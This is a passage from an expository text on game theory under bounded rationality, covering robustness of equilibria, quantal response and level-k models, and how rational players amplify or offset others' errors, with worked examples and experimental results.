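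### How many mistakes an equilibrium can take

These tests apply only as mistakes become vanishingly rare. If hunting hare paid 3.99 instead of 3, both hunting stag would still be a proper equilibrium, but a hunter should switch to hare if the partner fails to hunt stag more than 0.25 percent of the time.

Shin, Rob and Morris (1995) introduced a way to measure this tolerance in *p-Dominance and Belief Potential*. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's strategy is a best response whenever the probability that all the others play their parts is at least p, whatever they do the rest of the time. The smallest such p shows how many mistakes the equilibrium can take. Consider a player who is thinking of switching to some other strategy. Let L be the loss from switching if the others play their parts, and let G be the most that the switch could gain if they don't. The player should not switch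 as long as pL ≥ (1 − p)G, so the smallest p is

p = G / (G + L).

If there are several strategies to switch to, the one with the highest p sets the limit.

In the stag hunt, a hunter who switches from stag to hare loses 4 − 3 = 1 if the partner hunts stag and gains 3 − 0 = 3 if the partner doesn't. This gives p = 3/4, so stag remains a best response as long as the partner fails to hunt stag at most 25 percent of the time. The general bound based on total variation distance guarantees this only up to 12.5 percent. At 25 percent, stag is still a best response, but the hunter's average payoff has fallen from 4 to 3.

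The hare equilibrium has lower welfare than the stag equilibrium but tolerates three times as many mistakes. Switching from hare to stag loses 3 if the partner hunts hare and gains 1 if the partner hunts stag, so p is 1/4, and hare remains a best response even if the partner hunts stag 75 percent of the time.

In the committee with the option to storm out, switching from no to yes loses nothing if the other member votes no and gains 1 if they vote yes, so the smallest p for both voting no is 1. This equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect, but voting no stops being a best response if the other member votes yes by mistake even once in a million times. For both voting yes, the smallest p is 2/3, so voting yes remains a best response if the other member makes mistakes up to a third of the time, even if every mistake is a walkout.

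When everyone's cooperation is needed, larger groups can tolerate only a lower rate of mistakes per person. Suppose ten hunters each get 4 if all of them hunt stag, but a stag hunter gets 0 if anyone fails to show up. Hunting hare always pays 3. If each of the others independently shows up with probability q, stag is a best response when 4q⁹ ≥ 3. This requires q to be at least 0.75^(1/9), or about 0.969, so each hunter can fail at most about 3.1 percent of the time. With 100 hunters, the limit is about 0.29 percent.

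These figures also depend on whether the hunters fail independently. If no two of the nine other hunters ever failed on the same day, each could fail at most about 2.8 percent of the time (25/9). If all nine always failed on the same days, say because of rain, each could fail up to 25 percent of the time.

### How a small doubt can spread

A much smaller chance of failure can destroy cooperation if the hunters have different information about when the failure will happen. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely kinds of weather. In weather 1, the first hunter cannot hunt stag because of a bad leg. In all other weather, the payoffs are as usual. The second hunter cannot tell weather 1 from 2, 3 from 4, and so on. The first hunter cannot tell 2 from 3, 4 from 5, and so on.

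In weather 1 or 2, the second hunter thinks there is at least a 50 percent chance that the first is hunting hare. That is more than 25 percent, so the second hunts hare too. In weather 2 or 3, the first hunter then thinks there is at least a 50 percent chance that the second is hunting hare, and also hunts hare. The same reasoning applies at each step up to weather 1,000, so both hunters always hunt hare, even though the leg is a problem only once in 1,000 days.

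In *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, Kajii and Morris (1995) proved that such chains cannot overturn an equilibrium if the players' values of p add up to less than 1. The sum is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 for hunting hare, but 3/2 for hunting stag. They also found that a chain can start in some games with only one equilibrium, even though everyone would strictly lose by switching from it. But the chain depends on long sequences of overlapping doubts. They showed that when players' information is independent, every equilibrium in which everyone would strictly lose by switching survives a small enough chance of trouble. The 25 percent limit therefore applies to a partner who fails at random, not to one whose failures the hunters can partly foresee.

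### When the set of equilibria jumps

Anderlini and Canning (2001) approached the problem more generally in *Structural stability implies robustness to bounded rationality*. Their framework has a parameter t, such as a payoff, and a measure of how far behaviour is from full rationality, such as exploitability. The measure is zero in an exact equilibrium. E(t, ε) is the set of possible behaviours within ε of full rationality when the parameter is t, so E(t, 0) is the set of exact equilibria.

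- A model is structurally stable at t if a small change in t causes only a small change in the set of exact equilibria.
- A model is robust to bounded rationality at t if, for small ε and parameters t′ near t, everything in E(t′, ε) is close to something in E(t′, 0).

Anderlini and Canning proved that a model is structurally stable if and only if it is robust to bounded rationality. An earlier version of their paper, *Structural stability and robustness to bounded rationality* (2000), lists imperfect optimisation, mistaken expectations and arbitrary behaviour by some of the players among the departures from rationality that the theorem covers.

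For the first direction of the proof, suppose the model is not structurally stable because some equilibrium at t disappears when the parameter changes slightly to t′. Payoffs have hardly changed, so players who keep behaving as before are still almost fully rational. Their behaviour belongs to E(t′, ε) for a tiny ε but is far from every exact equilibrium at t′, so the model is not robust.

Suppose that the model is not robust. Then there is a sequence of parameters approaching t, with behaviour at each parameter that gets closer to full rationality but stays far from every exact equilibrium at that parameter. This behaviour has a limit, which is an exact equilibrium at t because payoffs vary continuously. If the model were structurally stable, the nearby parameters would also have exact equilibria close to this limit. The behaviour would then be close to an exact equilibrium, which is a contradiction.

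A version of the two-option committee shows the jump. Each member now gets a bonus of t for voting yes, whatever the result.

| Bonus t | Exact equilibria | Gain from switching if both vote no |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | Both yes; both no; each votes yes 10% of the time | 0 |
| 0 | Both yes; both no | 0 |
| 0.01 | Both yes | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | Both yes | 0.3 |

The critical point is t = 0, because both voting no stops being an equilibrium as soon as the bonus is positive. When the bonus is 0.01, exact theory predicts that both members vote yes, for a total welfare of 2.02. But members who overlook a gain of 0.01 may keep voting no, which gives a total welfare of 0. When the bonus is 0.3, they would have to overlook a gain thirty times as large to keep voting no.

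Radner's result about collusion fits the same pattern. The parameter here is 1/T, where T is the number of rounds in a prisoner's dilemma. When 1/T is zero, the game never ends, and lasting cooperation is an exact equilibrium for players who care about their average payoff, because a single gain of 2 does not change an average over infinitely many rounds. When 1/T is positive, however small, that equilibrium disappears. A long game is therefore close to a critical point, which is why a small ε is enough to restore cooperation.

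A later paper, *Further results on structural stability and robustness to bounded rationality* (Yu, Yang and Wang, 2016), proved under weaker assumptions that models of this type are stable and robust for "almost all" parameter values, so critical points are exceptions. In the committee game, the only critical point among small bonuses is t = 0.

This helps little if the bonus is 0.01. The game is stable at that bonus, but only in the sense that the outcome where both members vote no is ruled out once they respond to gains smaller than 0.01. If they overlook gains of up to 0.05, any bonus up to 0.05 may fail to change their votes. The bonus is also unlikely to be a random number. A chair who pays it personally will want to make it as small as possible, which puts the committee very close to the critical point.

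*(λ,ϵ)-stable model and essential equilibria* (Miyazaki and Azuma, 2013) instead studies small changes in the rationality of players who are already imperfectly rational. For a committee whose members overlook gains of up to 0.05, the important threshold is a bonus of 0.05, not zero.

Players can also move from one equilibrium to another even when the whole set of equilibria is stable. The stag hunt is structurally stable when the payoff for hunting hare is 3, and all three of its equilibria persist if that payoff changes slightly. A few mistakes could still lead the hunters to switch from stag to hare.

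### Rare mistakes of any kind

In an ε-equilibrium, players may make mistakes all the time as long as each mistake lowers their payoff only slightly. In *Bounded Rationality and Correlated Equilibria*, Germano and Zuazo-Garin (2015) instead limit how often players make mistakes and assume nothing about what the mistakes are or how much they lower payoffs.

They start from correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. It is a probability distribution over combinations of strategies such that players who learn only their own part have no reason to depart from it. In the game of chicken, a traffic light could signal one driver, chosen at random, to go and the other to swerve. A driver signaled to go gets 2 by obeying and 1 by swerving, and a driver signaled to swerve gets −2 by obeying and −4 by going straight, so both obey. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium,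 with each player's part drawn independently.

Aumann showed in 1987 that play forms a correlated equilibrium if the players' rationality is common knowledge and they have a common prior. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A common prior means that the players' beliefs differ only because they have received different information.

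Germano and Zuazo-Garin keep the common prior but weaken the assumption about rationality. An outcome is p-rational if it can arise when, in every situation, each player assigns a probability of at least p to all the others being rational. (This p has a different meaning from the p in p-dominance.) To calculate these outcomes, they split each strategy into a rational copy and a non-rational copy. The rational copies must be best responses. Whichever copy a player uses, the probability that all the others are using rational copies must be at least p, and this is the only restriction on the non-rational copies.

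When p = 0, any behaviour is possible. As p rises, the set of possible outcomes shrinks continuously until, at p = 1, it consists of exactly the correlated equilibria. *Incomplete Information Robustness* (2025) gives a separate reason to expect correlated equilibria. In a game where players have private information, a tiny chance of different payoffs can move play away from every ordinary equilibrium while keeping it close to a correlated one.

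Limiting how often players make mistakes allows very different behaviour from limiting how much payoff they lose. In the committee with a bonus of 0.01, a rational member always votes yes. The conditions above then imply that both vote yes with probability at least p², which is about 98 percent when p is 0.99. A smaller positive bonus would not change this. Yet both members can vote no every time in an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.01. Their payoffs are then nearly optimal, but their behaviour is p-rational only for p = 0, because neither member ever makes the rational choice.

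Some predictions don't assume that players know each other to be rational. In *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) identified the actions that players use in equilibrium in almost all two-player zero-sum games. They assumed that each player is rational and that plausible actions remain plausible after players rule out the implausible ones. Their result doesn't determine how often players use each action, and it doesn't cover players who make mistakes themselves.

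### Measuring rationality from observed play

Germano and Zuazo-Garin use data on how people played to look for the largest p that makes the observed pattern p-rational. Each player's choices are then consistent with maximising payoffs at least a share p of the time.

| Game | Largest p |
|---|---|
| Penalty kicks in professional football | 0.96 |
| Ordinary matching pennies | 0.96 |
| Game solvable by two rounds of eliminating dominated strategies | 0.86 |
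| Lopsided matching pennies | 0.80 |
| Game solvable by three such rounds | 0.79 |
| Kreps game | 0.70 |

The last of these is an experiment by Goeree and Holt on a game that David Kreps devised:

| | Left | Middle | Non-Nash | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 200, 50 | 0, 45 | 10, 30 | 20, −250 |
| Bottom | 0, −250 | 10, −100 | 30, 30 | 50, 40 |

The column player never chooses Non-Nash in any Nash equilibrium, but about two thirds of column players in the experiment chose it. Germano and Zuazo-Garin nevertheless calculate that at least 70 percent of each side's choices were consistent with maximising payoffs.

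The high figure makes sense because most people responded well to how the others played. About 68 percent of row players chose Top. Against the row players as a whole, Non-Nash always paid 30, while the average payoffs were −46 for Left, −1.4 for Middle and −157 for Right. Against the column players, Top paid about 58 on average and Bottom about 21. So roughly two thirds of the choices on each side were best responses to the other side's overall behaviour, even though the combined play was far from any Nash equilibrium.

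A low value of p may reflect mistaken expectations rather than irrationality. Germano and Zuazo-Garin describe two people who want to meet but prefer different places. If each always goes to the other's favourite place, they never meet, and the largest p is 0. Yet each may be making the best choice given a wrong guess about where the other will be. Without a common prior, p is therefore only a lower bound on how often people maximise their payoffs.

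## Models of systematic error

Neither p-rationality nor ε-equilibrium specifies what mistakes people make, although in the committee game the kind of mistake determined whether an equilibrium survived. Behavioural game theorists therefore model the mistakes and fit their models to experiments. Some models describe players who know how others behave but choose imprecisely. Others describe players who choose precisely but misjudge how others will behave, or who dislike risk in a way that standard payoffs leave out.

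### Quantal response equilibrium

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed quantal response equilibrium in 1995. It describes noisy players who choose better options more often. In its usual form, the logit form, a player uses strategy j with probability

Pⱼ = exp(λuⱼ) / Σₖ exp(λuₖ),

where uⱼ is the expected payoff from strategy j and the sum runs over all of the player's strategies. A strategy that pays d more than another is exp(λd) times as likely. If λ is 1, a strategy that pays 1 more is 2.7 times as likely, and if λ is 3, it is 20 times as likely. When λ is 0, the player picks every strategy with equal probability. As λ grows without limit, mistakes die out and play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

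The "equilibrium" part means that players correctly anticipate each other's mistakes. In the stag hunt, let s be the probability that each hunter hunts stag. Stag then pays 4s and hare pays 3, so the logit formula becomes

ln(s / (1 − s)) = λ(4s − 3).

When λ is 1, the only solution is s ≈ 0.06, so the hunters nearly always hunt hare. Solutions in which they mostly hunt stag appear only once λ reaches about 3.6, where each hunts stag 92.5 percent of the time. Stag is a best response as long as the partner fails at most 25 percent of the time, but logit hunters can't sustain it if they fail more than about 7.5 percent of the time. Each hunter's failures lower the other's expected payoff from hunting stag. The other then loses less by making mistakes, and so makes them more often.

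The model does well when mistakes lose players less money but the Nash equilibrium stays the same. *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001) tests such a case with the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each claim an amount from 180 to 300 cents. Both receive the lower claim, and the player with the higher claim also pays a penalty to the other. Each player wants to claim slightly less than the other, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 180, whatever the size of the penalty. Nearly 80 percent of players claimed 180 when the penalty was 180 cents, but about the same share claimed 300 when it was 5 cents.

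In a repeated version of the traveler's dilemma with claims from 80 to 200, claims in the last three rounds averaged 195 when the penalty was 5 and 81 when it was 80. Goeree and Holt report that claims in the final rounds were close to a logit equilibrium.

### The matching pennies experiments

The lopsided matching pennies game from earlier sections was one of three that Goeree and Holt tested. They paired 50 students at random and had them play each game once, for payoffs in cents:

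| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | X, 40 | 40, 80 |
| Bottom | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

One of the row player's payoffs, X, was 80, 320 or 44. In a Nash equilibrium, the row player's probabilities make the column player indifferent between Left and Right. The column player's payoffs are the same in all three games, so the row player should choose Top 50 percent of the time in each. Only the column player should react to X.

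| X | Nash equilibrium: Top, Left | Observed: Top, Left |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50%, 50% | 48%, 48% |
| 320 | 50%, 12.5% | 96%, 16% |
| 44 | 50%, 90.9% | 8%, 80% |

(Levine's *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* gives the probability of Left in the last game as 87.5 percent, but the row player is indifferent only when it is 10/11, or about 90.9 percent.) When people play these games repeatedly, row players still respond to their own payoffs, though less strongly.

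Quantal response equilibrium correctly predicts the direction of the deviation. In the 320 game, noise makes column players choose Left more than 12.5 percent of the time, so Top becomes the better choice for row players. But more noise also pushes row players back towards 50 percent. If both players have the same λ, no logit equilibrium has row players choosing Top more than about 85 percent of the time in the 320 game, or less than about 35 percent in the 44 game. The model therefore explains at most about three quarters of the gap between 50 and 96 percent in the 320 game, and a little over a third of the gap between 50 and 8 percent in the 44 game. Its fit in the 320 game is worse than this suggests, because the λ that produces 85 percent Top also produces 30 percent Left, almost twice the observed share.

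Altruism could explain some of the rest. In the 320 game, a column player who chooses Left when the row player chooses Top gives up 40 cents, but the row player gains 280. Levine reports that quantal response and altruism together explain the 320 game quite well, but only about half of the result in the 44 game.

Giving each player a separate λ removes the gap. In the 44 game, this takes a λ of about 0.51 for row players and 0.04 for column players, with payoffs in cents. But it is hard to see why row players would be twelve times as precise. Given how column players behaved, Bottom paid row players only 4.8 cents more than Top on average, yet 92 percent chose Bottom. Column players had 33.6 cents at stake, and 20 percent chose the worse option. Perhaps row players weren't responding to column players' actual behaviour.

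### Rare overbids with many bidders

The logit formula can also explain why Levine's jar of pennies, which holds $3, sells for about $10. In a Nash equilibrium, no bidder loses money on average, because anyone can avoid a loss by bidding nothing.

Under the logit formula, the relative probability of two bids depends on the difference in their expected payoffs, which cannot exceed the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes. The highest possible bid therefore always has at least some fixed probability ρ, however many bidders there are and whatever the others do. If n people bid independently, the probability that at least one makes the highest bid is at least

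1 − (1 − ρ)ⁿ,

which approaches 1 as n grows.

Suppose people can bid any whole number of dollars from 0 to 10. The best outcome is to win the jar for nothing, a gain of $3, and the worst is to pay $10 for it, a loss of $7. If λ is 0.3 per dollar, a $10 bid is at least exp(−3), or about a twentieth, as likely as any other bid. With eleven possible bids, ρ is just under 0.5 percent. The chance that someone bids $10 is at least 14 percent with 30 bidders, 77 percent with 300 and 99 percent with 1,000. Such rare overbids would hardly change the average bid, but they can raise the seller's revenue, which is the highest bid.

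### Level-k and cognitive hierarchy

Level-k models drop the assumption that players anticipate each other correctly. A level-0 player chooses at random or picks something obvious. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on.

The standard illustration is a game in which everyone in a large group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. In the only Nash equilibrium, everyone picks 0, because two thirds of any positive average is less than the average. Level-0 players pick at random and average 50. Level-1 players expect that average and pick 33.3, level-2 players pick 22.2, and in general a level-k player picks

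gₖ = (2/3)gₖ₋₁ = 50 × (2/3)ᵏ.

A level-k player thinks everyone else is exactly one step behind. In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, players instead expect a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of players at level h is f(h) = e^(−τ)τʰ/h!, a Poisson distribution with average level τ. A level-k player knows the relative sizes of the lower levels but overlooks everyone at level k or above, and so picks

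gₖ = (2/3) × [f(0)g₀ + … + f(k − 1)gₖ₋₁] / [f(0) + … + f(k − 1)].

If τ is 1.5, for example, level-2 players think that 40 percent of the others are at level 0 and 60 percent at level 1. They expect an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and pick 26.7.

| Level | Share of players (τ = 1.5) | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
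| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

Level-k guesses approach the Nash equilibrium as the level rises, but cognitive hierarchy guesses never fall below about 22.3. That limit is two thirds of the average guess in this population, so it is the number most likely to win. A player who picks 0, the Nash strategy, does worse than one who thinks two or three steps ahead.

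Level-k also fits the lopsided matching pennies games surprisingly well. In the 320 game, a level-1 row player expects column players to choose at random, which gives an average of 180 from Top and 60 from Bottom, and so chooses Top. A level-1 column player is indifferent, while a level-2 column player expects Top and chooses Right. If all players are at level 1 or 2 and indifferent players split evenly, every row player chooses Top. If 32 percent of column players are at level 1, then 16 percent of column players choose Left, as observed. By the same reasoning, every row player chooses Bottom in the 44 game, and 80 percent of column players choose Left, as observed, if 40 percent of them are at level 1.

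This success is less impressive than it looks, because the share of players at each level is free to vary. *S Equilibrium* (Goeree and García-Pola, 2023) gives an example in which two players do best when one chooses A and the other chooses B. Level-1 players choose A and level-2 players choose B, so a mixture of the two levels can produce any share of A from 0 to 100 percent. If the levels have to follow a Poisson distribution, the share of A must lie between 50 and 62.5 percent.

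Goeree and García-Pola also tested two three-player games in which level-k predicts the same behaviour. People stated similar beliefs about the other players in both games but made significantly different choices. The level-1 choice was a best response to a much wider range of beliefs in one game than in the other. Level-k does not account for this difference because it uses only the best response to one particular belief at each level.

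People also don't best-respond as reliably as level-k players do. *M Equilibrium* (Goeree and Louis, 2021) reviews experiments in which players state what they expect others to do. In games with three strategies per player, typically only 45 to 75 percent of choices are best responses to the player's own stated beliefs, and mistakes that lose a lot of payoff are rarer than mistakes that lose little. This supports the quantal response idea of noisy choices. But the stated beliefs are often wrong, which counts against the assumption that players anticipate each other correctly. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer) combines the two approaches by allowing noisy players to underestimate how precisely others choose.

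### Distorted views of risk

In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. A "value function" describes how much each gain or loss matters to them. They tend to avoid risk with gains and accept it with losses, and they overweight small probabilities.

Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić (2025), in *How Irrationality Shapes Nash Equilibria*, examined how such preferences change the equilibria of an electricity market. Households buy electricity in advance at a fixed price. If a household uses more than it bought, it pays a random price for the difference, and if it uses less, it gets a refund at the same price. All households benefit when total purchases are close to total use.

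Suppose two households will use 7 and 4 units. The random price is 10 with 25 percent probability and 50 with 75 percent probability, so it averages 40, the same as the fixed price. Buying too much or too little then costs a household nothing on average. If the households don't mind risk, they care only that the total is 11, and every way of splitting 11 units between them is an equilibrium.

When the first household buys 8 units and the second buys 3, the first has paid 40 for a unit it won't use, and will either lose 30 or gain 10 on it. If it dislikes risk, it would rather buy slightly less. This moves the total away from 11, but the harm from a small change in the total is proportional to the square of the change, while the benefit of avoiding risk is proportional to the change itself. The 8–3 split therefore stops being an equilibrium. The 7–4 split remains one because neither household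 is exposed to the random price.

Krishnan K.S. and colleagues call an equilibrium "symmetric" for a household if the household's outcome doesn't depend on the random price, and "asymmetric" if it does. (The 7–4 split is symmetric in this sense, even though the households buy different amounts.) They proved that if a household always dislikes risk (its value function is strictly concave), every equilibrium that is asymmetric for that household disappears. When the fixed price equals the average random price, the equilibrium in which everyone buys exactly what they will use remains. At any other fixed price, none of the original equilibria remain if every household dislikes risk, although new ones may appear.

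Even a very slight dislike of risk can reduce infinitely many equilibria to one. This resembles the sudden jumps that Anderlini and Canning studied and has the same limitation. If the households hardly mind risk, they lose almost nothing by staying at the 8–3 split, so they may well stay there.

The result also uses only part of prospect theory. It assumes that households judge probabilities correctly, and the main theorems assume that they are risk-averse for losses as well as gains. Most economists would not call such risk aversion irrational. There may be additional equilibria if households seek risk when facing losses, but Krishnan K.S. and colleagues leave this case for later work.

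### Whether quantal response can fit anything

The logit formula is a special case of a model in which a player adds a random shock to the expected payoff of each strategy and chooses the strategy with the highest total. The shocks average zero and may represent miscalculations or preferences that the analyst left out. The model produces the logit formula if the shocks are independent draws from the same Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like shape.

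Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, showed that this general model can fit almost any data if researchers are free to choose the distributions of the shocks. In any finite game, it can reproduce every pattern of behaviour in which all strategies have positive probability. This holds even if the shocks to different strategies must be independent, or if they must follow the same distribution but may be correlated.

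For example, suppose option A pays 10 and option B pays 9. The shock to A is always zero, and the shock to B is +2 with probability 90 percent and −18 with probability 10 percent. The shock to B averages zero, since 0.9 × 2 = 0.1 × 18. But when it is +2, B seems to be worth 11, so the player chooses the worse option 90 percent of the time.

A good fit in a single game is therefore no evidence for quantal response equilibrium unless researchers restrict the shocks in advance. Haile and colleagues don't see this as a reason to abandon the model, and the logit form already imposes strong restrictions in many games. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, responded by placing conditions directly on the choice probabilities:

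- every strategy has positive probability;
- the probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs;
- a strategy becomes more likely if its own expected payoff rises and the others stay the same;
- strategies with higher expected payoffs are more likely.

The last condition rules out the example with A and B. Researchers can also compare different games. If the shocks and opponents' behaviour stay the same, removing one of a player's options should never make another option less likely.

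Under these conditions, the model can be wrong. Goeree and García-Pola tested a game in which both players choose a colour and have the following payoffs:

| Own choice | Other chooses red | Other chooses blue | Other chooses yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 100 | 80 | 10 |
| Blue | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Yellow | 80 | 100 | 40 |

Suppose blue is the most common choice. Yellow then pays more than red on average, so players should choose yellow more often than red. But when yellow is more common than red, yellow also pays more than blue, so players should choose yellow more often than blue. This contradicts the assumption. No regular quantal response equilibrium therefore has blue as the most common choice, yet 88 percent of choices in the experiment were blue.

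*Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2019) tests quantal response equilibrium in a series of matching pennies games without requiring the logit formula. The test rejected quantal response equilibrium for the players as a group, but for over half of the individual players it could not reject noisy responses to payoffs. Like the evidence from stated beliefs, these results count more against the equilibrium assumption than against the assumption of noisy choices.

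### M equilibrium

M equilibrium predicts a range of behaviour instead of using a specific formula for mistakes. It consists of a set of choices and a set of beliefs that satisfy two conditions. First, players are more likely to choose strategies they believe have higher expected payoffs. Second, players' beliefs about what others will do may be wrong, but the strategies must have the same order by expected payoff under those beliefs as under the others' actual behaviour.

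In an M equilibrium of the stag hunt, hunters who choose stag more often than hare must believe that stag pays more, and it must actually pay more, so each must hunt stag at least 75 percent of the time. Hunters who choose hare more often must hunt stag at most 50 percent of the time, which is low enough for hare to pay more. Apart from borderline cases, there are no other M equilibria. A hunter in the second range may believe that the partner hunts stag anywhere from 0 to 75 percent of the time, because hare seems better under any such belief.

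For Goeree and Holt's matching pennies games, the same conditions give these predictions:

| X | M equilibrium: Top | M equilibrium: Left | Observed: Top, Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 50% | 48%, 48% |
| 320 | 50–100% | 12.5–50% | 96%, 16% |
| 44 | 0–50% | 50–90.9% | 8%, 80% |

Both lopsided results fall within the predicted ranges, and the symmetric result is close to the single predicted point. Each range covers only about a fifth of the possible combinations of choices. The ranges also contain every regular quantal response equilibrium, whatever its formula. Goeree and Louis use this to answer the objection that quantal response can fit anything, since no regular quantal response equilibrium can explain behaviour outside the M equilibria. In a game with three players and three strategies each, an M equilibrium covers less than half a percent of the possible combinations.

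M equilibrium can still be far too permissive. If one option pays $10 and another pays nothing, it allows players to choose the worthless option up to half the time. It can also be too strict. Goeree and García-Pola describe a three-option game in which M equilibrium predicts that players choose each option equally often, but the actual shares were 14, 38 and 48 percent. The prediction failed because M equilibrium requires players' beliefs to rank all the options correctly, including the bad ones.

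S equilibrium requires players to identify only their best option correctly. It also limits how often they choose the others, and researchers can adjust this limit to narrow or widen the predictions. In experiments testing it, predicted ranges covering 5 percent of the possible choices captured 58 percent of the observed ones.

### Motives and shared mistakes

Most applications of these models assume that players care only about their own earnings. Under the logit formula, turning down money therefore counts as a mistake, which is more likely when the amount is small. This makes spite hard to distinguish from noise, since people are also more tempted to hurt someone when it costs them little.

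Two of Goeree and Holt's experiments help to separate them. The first player makes either a safe move or a risky one, and the second player can punish the risky move at a cost of 2 cents. The risky move raises the second player's earnings in one game and lowers them in the other. The cost of punishing is the same in both games, so the logit formula with a fixed λ gives the same rate of punishment. But second players punished more often when the risky move had hurt them, so resentment mattered. Cost clearly mattered too, because in that game they punished about half of all risky moves when punishing cost 2 cents and none when it cost 40 cents.

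Researchers can add altruism or spite to the payoffs, as Levine did for matching pennies, but each addition makes the model easier to fit to any result.

These models also usually treat players' mistakes as independent. Level-k players share a bias because they all reason from the same level 0, but how far each player reasons is independent of how far the others do. Real mistakes may have a common cause, such as a thick glass bottom that makes a jar look fuller than it is to everyone bidding on it. If 30 bidders each overbid 0.5 percent of the time, the chance that at least one does so is 14 percent when their mistakes are independent, but only 0.5 percent when they all overbid on the same occasions. Correlation makes harm more likely when it requires several mistakes at once, as when one storm stops both of a firm's suppliers.

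## How rational players amplify or offset the errors of others

When only some players make a mistake, the rest may respond to it. If a few shops charge too much, their competitors can profitably raise prices too, and the error spreads. If a few farmers plant too much wheat, the expected price falls and other farmers plant less, which offsets part of the excess. Actions are strategic complements if a player wants to do more when others do more, as with the shops' prices, and strategic substitutes if the player wants to do less, as with the wheat.

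*Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality* (Haltiwanger and Waldman, 1985) studies groups that mix sophisticated players, who correctly anticipate what everyone will do, with naive players, who don't. Sophisticated players have a disproportionate effect on the outcome when actions are substitutes, and naive players do when actions are complements. *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements* (Haltiwanger and Waldman, 1989) applies the result for complements to whole economies.

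### A formula for the effect of a bias

Suppose a large group is at an equilibrium, and each rational player's best response rises by b for each unit rise in the group's average action. A share μ of the players then becomes biased and acts d above the equilibrium, whatever the others do. Let m be the resulting change in the average. The biased players contribute μd to it. The rational players, who are a share 1 − μ of the group, each move by bm. So

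m = μd + (1 − μ)bm, which gives m = μd / (1 − (1 − μ)b).

If a fifth of the players are biased by 10, the results are:

| b | Change in average before adjustment | Each rational player's adjustment | Change in average after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (complements) | 2 | +6.4 | 7.1 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| −0.9 (substitutes) | 2 | −1.0 | 1.2 |

If all players were biased, the average would rise by 10. If only a fifth were biased, it would rise by 71 percent of that amount with complements (b = 0.9) and by 12 percent with substitutes (b = −0.9). For the average to rise by 5, 9 percent of players would have to be biased with complements and 66 percent with substitutes.

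In the two-thirds guessing game, b is 2/3. If 22 percent of players guess at random, averaging 50, and everyone else knows this and best-responds, the average is about 23 and the best guess is about 15. The rational players guess far above the Nash equilibrium of 0 because they correctly anticipate the other players' guesses.

The formula assumes that biased players ignore what others do. If they instead respond to the average like everyone else but always add 10, the change is μd / (1 − b). When b is 0.9, the change is 20, almost three times as much as before, because the biased players now amplify their own error. When b is −0.9, the change is about 1.1.

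When actions are substitutes, rational players also offset errors only if they don't overcorrect. Suppose they react to the average they last saw. When b is −0.9, the average starts 2 too high, then is 0.6 too high, then 1.6, and eventually settles at 1.2 too high. When b is −2, each correction is 1.6 times as large as the one before, so the average swings more and more widely. Rational players can avoid this by anticipating each other's corrections.

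In this linear game only the average bias matters, so errors in opposite directions cancel, but in other games they may not. *Rational Expectations in the Aggregate* (Haltiwanger and Waldman, 1989) found that expectations that are right only on average typically lead to a different equilibrium from expectations that are right for each person. For example, suppose people will go to a party only if they expect at least 60 percent of the guests to come. If half of them expect 80 percent and half expect 20 percent, only the first half will go. The average forecast of 50 percent is then right, but if each person's forecast were right, either everyone would go or nobody would.

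### Experiments on prices

In an experiment published in 2001, Ernst Fehr and Jean-Robert Tyran tested how errors spread among people setting prices. Participants played in groups of four and did better by charging more when the others charged more. Partway through, the experimenters cut the money supply by two thirds and told everyone. In equilibrium, prices should fall by two thirds at once, leaving real earnings unchanged. Prices adjusted almost at once when participants saw their earnings in real terms and played against computers that they knew would best-respond, but took many rounds to come down when participants saw nominal earnings and played against each other. With nominal earnings and computer opponents, the delay was small, so individual confusion explains only a little of the delay among human players, who mostly kept prices high because they expected others to.

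In a second study (2008), Fehr and Tyran compared complements with substitutes. Prices reached the new equilibrium very quickly under substitutes, but slowly and with sizeable losses under complements. Participants' expectations were also more accurate under substitutes. The formula leaves out this difference in accuracy because it treats the share of biased players as fixed.

A market experiment by Peter Heemeijer, Cars Hommes, Joep Sonnemans and Jan Tuinstra, published in 2009, suggests why people learn faster under substitutes. Six people repeatedly forecast a price that depended on their average forecast. The equilibrium price was 60 in both versions, but raising the average forecast by 1 raised the price by about 0.95 in one version and lowered it by about 0.95 in the other. Prices quickly settled near 60 when higher forecasts lowered them, but stayed away from 60 for long periods in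 the other version.

If everyone forecasts 70, the price in the first version is about 69.5, so everyone is almost right and has little reason to change their forecast. In the second version, the price is about 50.5, and everyone can see that they were badly wrong. Complements therefore let a group end up far from equilibrium while each member loses very little by not best-responding, much like Akerlof and Yellen's near-rational firms.

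### Noisy voters

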